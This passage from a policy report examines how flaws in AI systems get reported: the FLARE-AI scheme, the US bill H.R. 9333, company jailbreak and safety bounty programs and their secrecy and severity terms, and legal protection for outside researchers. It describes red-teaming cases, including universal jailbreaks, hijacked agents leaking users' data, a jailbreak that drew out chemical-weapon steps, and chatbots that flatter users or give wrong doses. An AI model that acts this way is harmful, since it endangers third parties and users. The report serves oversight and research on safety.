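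More reports would not necessarily be better. In the *Wired* article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) quotes no opponents of the project but relays two cautions from Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the 2025 paper. She says that operators of such schemes have to manage large numbers of reports, many of which may not be serious, and that they need credible organizations behind them. Making it easy to send one report to many organizations could add to the volume. If people sent each of 1,000 trivial reports to 12 organizations, the recipients would have 12,000 to read in total. Security researchers who tried the prototypes suggested software that recognizes near-duplicates, since many people may submit slight variations of one jailbreak.

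Longpre and colleagues name several other risks. Attackers could target a collection of unpatched flaws or abuse the routing system. Large companies can more easily afford than small ones to connect their software to machine-readable reports. Any list of flaw categories reflects a view of how AI should behave, which others may dispute. A reporting form also doesn't settle whether a company can sue the person who fills it in.

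Keeping reports off a central server reduces the danger from attackers, but it also leaves the public with nothing to search or count. Knight's comparison of FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that compiles users' reports of service outages, is therefore too generous. Unless finders choose to send their reports to a public database, outsiders can't see how many people reported the same flaw or whether the company did anything about it. The proposed Center was supposed to provide that information.

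### The bill in Congress

A federal bill would create a central store of AI flaw reports. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 18. The version that went through committee is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in consultation with CISA, run a voluntary program for reporting, collecting and tracking AI flaws.

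NIST would bring together companies, researchers and civil society groups to work on shared definitions, measures of severity and norms for publishing flaws. It would also create a national database or adapt an existing one, a job it could give to a university or research institution. Carnegie Mellon would seem to qualify. NIST would have to report to Congress within three years, but the bill sets no deadline for the database and authorizes no money for it.

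The bill's definition of a flaw is almost identical to FLARE-AI's. Both closely follow the 2025 paper's definition, which includes violations of implicit policies. The bill adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or harm, as Longpre and colleagues also note just after their definition, so the pharmacist's wrong dose would count.

However, the bill contains no safe harbor, so she would get no legal protection for reporting it. A company could still ban or sue her over her automated testing, and it would have no duty to answer her or fix the chatbot. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbors "essential", but the bill adopts the part of their proposal that requires the least of companies.

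The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 unanimously, by 29–0 according to its *Full Committee Markup* page. Some accounts give the vote as 35–0, possibly because the page shows that count for the bills listed on either side. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. H.R. 9333 was presumably among them, and no floor vote was apparent by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

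The same thing happened to its predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), or H.R. 9720, which Ross and Beyer introduced with Jay Obernolte on September 20, 2024. The bill would have directed NIST to update the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalog of software vulnerabilities, to cover AI, and to study voluntary reporting of AI incidents. The committee approved it five days later, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* entry lists no later action.

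The 2024 bill came six months before the paper, so its idea of having NIST collect reports of AI vulnerabilities didn't come from the paper. The paper probably did influence the 2026 version. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on that version, and the shared definition is hard to explain any other way. "Flaw" is now the central term, so the bill plainly covers safety problems that no attacker exploits. The instruction to consider machine-readable and interoperable systems also fits FLARE-AI's design, though many people who run databases want the same.

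The sponsors describe a narrower program than the bill allows. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Rep. Deborah Ross's office, presents the program as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models and doesn't mention outside researchers. The bill doesn't restrict who may report, and it also calls for NIST to assess how universities, nonprofits and civil society groups could share information. If NIST followed the sponsors' description, the database could consist mostly of what companies choose to disclose about themselves, and the public would still depend on in-house evaluation.

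## Have AI companies opened their programs and protected outside researchers?

In February 2025, a month before the flaw-reporting paper came out, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major AI developer offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The finding came from a review of seven companies in the 2024 safe harbor paper. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have widened what they accept, and HackerOne has written a standard safe harbor for AI research. But the programs that pay for jailbreaks require secrecy, few companies want reports of false or harmful answers, and the law gives little protection to researchers whose work a company dislikes.

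### What companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Companies that mention AI mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All 9 policies that mention unauthorized access to data accept reports of it, but only 3 of the 11 that mention jailbreaks and 1 of the 7 that mention hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) accept reports of those.

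Only 5% of the companies accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, although these problems account for 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues analyzed. The 41% may be too high because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, but the gap is very large.

Companies had started to cover AI in their policies before the 2025 paper appeared. At least 20 changed their policies on AI flaws in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, so little of the trend can be due to the paper.

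The main programs at five large developers differ in what they accept and on what terms:

| Program | Accepts | Jailbreaks | Entry and secrecy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other AI abuse | No | Public | Paid |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Yes | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, weapons program | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | By application, with a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $25,000 in 2025 |
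| Anthropic, cyber program | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Yes | Public, no non-disclosure agreement | None |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse issues | No | Public | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Meta, bug bounty | Privacy and security issues | No | Public | Paid |
| xAI, bug bounty | Security issues | No, email only | Public | Up to $20,000 |

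OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It resembles the flaw bounty that the 2025 paper called for but covers much less, mainly problems with agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf. An attacker might trick an agent into leaking its user's private information. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The pharmacist from the invented example could show that a wrong dose is harmful, but she wouldn't know how to fix the model.

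Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's program in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that hallucinations are out of scope, so the pharmacist would not receive a reward there either.

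Meta's bug bounty program covered only privacy and security in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that it still excluded jailbreaks a year later. In a security notice valid until June 2026, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address and caps at $200 what a researcher can recover from the company in a dispute over its bounty program.

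### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

According to SecurityWeek, Google explained the exclusion in its announcement by saying that a reward program isn't the right format for problems with content. In its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, Google also argues that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

The argument about sessions holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, since nobody else is affected. It is weak when the answer helps someone build a weapon, because the victims would be other people. It also doesn't fit the pharmacist's finding, because a parent who asks an ordinary question hasn't tricked the chatbot, and the person at risk is a child who never used it.

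Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that jailbreaks need long-term work to fix. When they tried the feedback tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgment. A separate form for illegal content warned that Google might not act on a report.

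A feedback button could still be useful for ordinary flaws. It can record the model and the conversation automatically, and developers told the FLARE-AI team that they often lack these details. If Google added a text box and a way to follow up, the pharmacist might find the button easier to use than a bounty program.

### Secrecy and grading

The best-paid jailbreak programs are the most closed. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a continuing program and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's program grew out of an invitation-only bounty. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 when it first opened its unreleased safeguards to testing, and raised the maximum to $25,000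 in a later round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the secrecy terms. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement imposes confidentiality on all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn another company whose model has the same flaw. "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes that a coordinator send such warnings, so a researcher who signs one of these agreements may have to choose between the reward and the kind of disclosure the paper recommends.

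Some of this material is kept secret for good reason, since a prompt that extracts weapons instructions is dangerous in itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. This would preserve most of the safety benefit of secrecy while letting the public learn that a model had failed, which a company may prefer to avoid.

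Anthropic already allows more openness for cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one for Claude Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government reportedly shut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak within days of its launch. They infer this from the timing, and Anthropic may instead consider weapons information harder to contain. The program shows that a leading developer can accept jailbreak reports without demanding indefinite silence, but it covers only one kind of harm in one model and doesn't pay for submissions.

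Developers also grade the reports they receive, often using rubrics researchers can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, so he has better access than most outsiders. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper write that companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own timelines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. Its scoring combines four things:

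- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise the combined score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. This limits how far a company can play down a finding, though the company still assigns the individual scores.

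On the scale, a jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and gets full marks if it is public. A researcher could therefore raise a finding's severity score by publishing it. That is reasonable for a measure of current danger, but a company that tied payment to the scale would need to set the reward when the report arrived.

### Reports that go unanswered

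In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, even though xAI promises on its *Trust & Safety* page to take every report seriously.

He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism.

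The evidence for this motive is thin. OpenAI's lobbying doesn't explain why xAI failed to answer an email, which would also happen if too few people handled the inbox. Companies also create written records of known problems whenever they accept ordinary security reports, and many pay for those reports. Liability may well make lawyers cautious about weapons or medical advice, where the possible damages are larger, but nobody has shown that it caused any particular report to go unanswered.

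### The cost of reading reports

The work that reports create gives companies a better excuse. Rewards themselves are fairly cheap. By October 2025 Google had paid a little over $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek, compared with about $12 million for all its bounties in 2024 alone. But staff also have to read the reports that earn nothing and try to reproduce the flaws they describe, and AI tools make it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

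Many program rules seem meant to control this burden. Two of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied require finders to disclose their use of AI. xAI rejects unverified results from automated tools. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce information that is easy to find with a search engine, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* have a similar exclusion. Those filters seem sensible because such reports rarely reveal a new danger.

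OpenAI's threshold for hijacked agents, which requires an attack to work at least 50% of the time, is harder to defend. It does save reviewers effort, since a reviewer who tries such an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With the pharmacist's 9% error rate, a reviewer would need about 37 tries for the same chance.

However, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high. An attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 agents if someone aimed it at 1,000. The post also quotes program rules that accept less reliable attacks if they have a high impact and the researcher proves that the result wasn't a fluke. That is a better standard than a fixed percentage, but the finder has to do more of the testing. This is fair to a security professional hoping for a reward,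 but less fair to a parent who comes across a flaw.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

A researcher who gets no reward may still want a promise that the company won't sue. Piao and colleagues found that about two thirds of the policies that mention AI include some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the others, but those clauses don't necessarily cover safety research. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of identifying a reportable vulnerability, so a scientist who wants to measure how often Claude flatters its users might not qualify.

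On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) released its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment for companies that use its platform. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, give researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support them if someone else brings a claim. The commitment covers unintended outputs and safety bypasses as well as security flaws, and HackerOne lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations it aligns with. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, co-wrote the paper.

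HackerOne also tells companies not to decide on their own whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. This addresses one of the main complaints about earlier safe harbors. But if the company and the researcher can't agree, HackerOne only advises them to consult best practices and standards, and doesn't provide an arbitrator.

The commitment applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, so the maker of a parenting app couldn't protect the pharmacist from a claim by the developer of the underlying model. Adopting the commitment doesn't change a program's scope, so a company can offer the safe harbor and still refuse to pay for reports of jailbreaks.

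It is also unclear which companies have adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research. Participating programs display a badge, but HackerOne's announcement and guide don't name any adopters. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has accepted these terms. New programs get HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research by default, while companies must opt in to the AI version. Making both the default would probably increase adoption more than appealing again to companies' goodwill.

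### What the law protects

Researchers depend on these promises because US law gives them little other protection. The Justice Department's 2022 policy discourages prosecution of good-faith security research, but Cohen told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also can't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

In the copyright rulemaking that ended in October 2024, researchers sought an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on circumventing technical locks, for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI. This would include testing models for bias and discrimination, as Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions* explains. The Copyright Office refused. One of its officials said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research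 Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201, and that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on exemptions from Section 1201, had supported the request. The Librarian of Congress adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

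Perlmutter had a point, since a copyright exemption wouldn't stop a company from banning the pharmacist's account. But it would have removed one possible ground for a lawsuit. Researchers kept the existing exemption for good-faith security research. Nobody opposed its renewal, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's rule. The exemption may help someone looking for a security hole in an AI product, but is less likely to help someone studying bias. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

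Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures on advanced AI from seven states, including laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. It found no safe harbor in any of them for security researchers who use AI models to test other systems. The measures don't punish researchers, but they require developers to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Disclose.io worries that developers will therefore block more legitimate security work, though it presents this as an inference and notes that companies refused many requests for help with such work before the bills existed.

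Connecticut's law excludes authorized access from its definition of a cyberattack. This helps a security tester who has a client's written permission, but it is less useful to someone testing a chatbot against its maker's wishes, because the tester and the company would be arguing about whether the testing was authorized.

The strongest written protection is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. This covers lawsuits and, on a natural reading, account bans.

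To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless exceptional circumstances require a longer delay. Transluce generally allows up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities.

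The code also asks signatories to give enough evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the code's final version requires developers to seek external evaluation in most cases.

But companies choose these evaluators by criteria they publish, and the promise not to retaliate appears to cover only the people they choose. The pharmacist, using her own account, would probably not be protected. Her finding might not count anyway, because the chapter covers systemic risks from the most advanced models, and a wrong medicine dose is unlikely to be one. Even a researcher who finds a biological weapons jailbreak through a company's bounty could remain bound by its non-disclosure agreement, while an evaluator selected under the code could publish a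 similar finding after six weeks.
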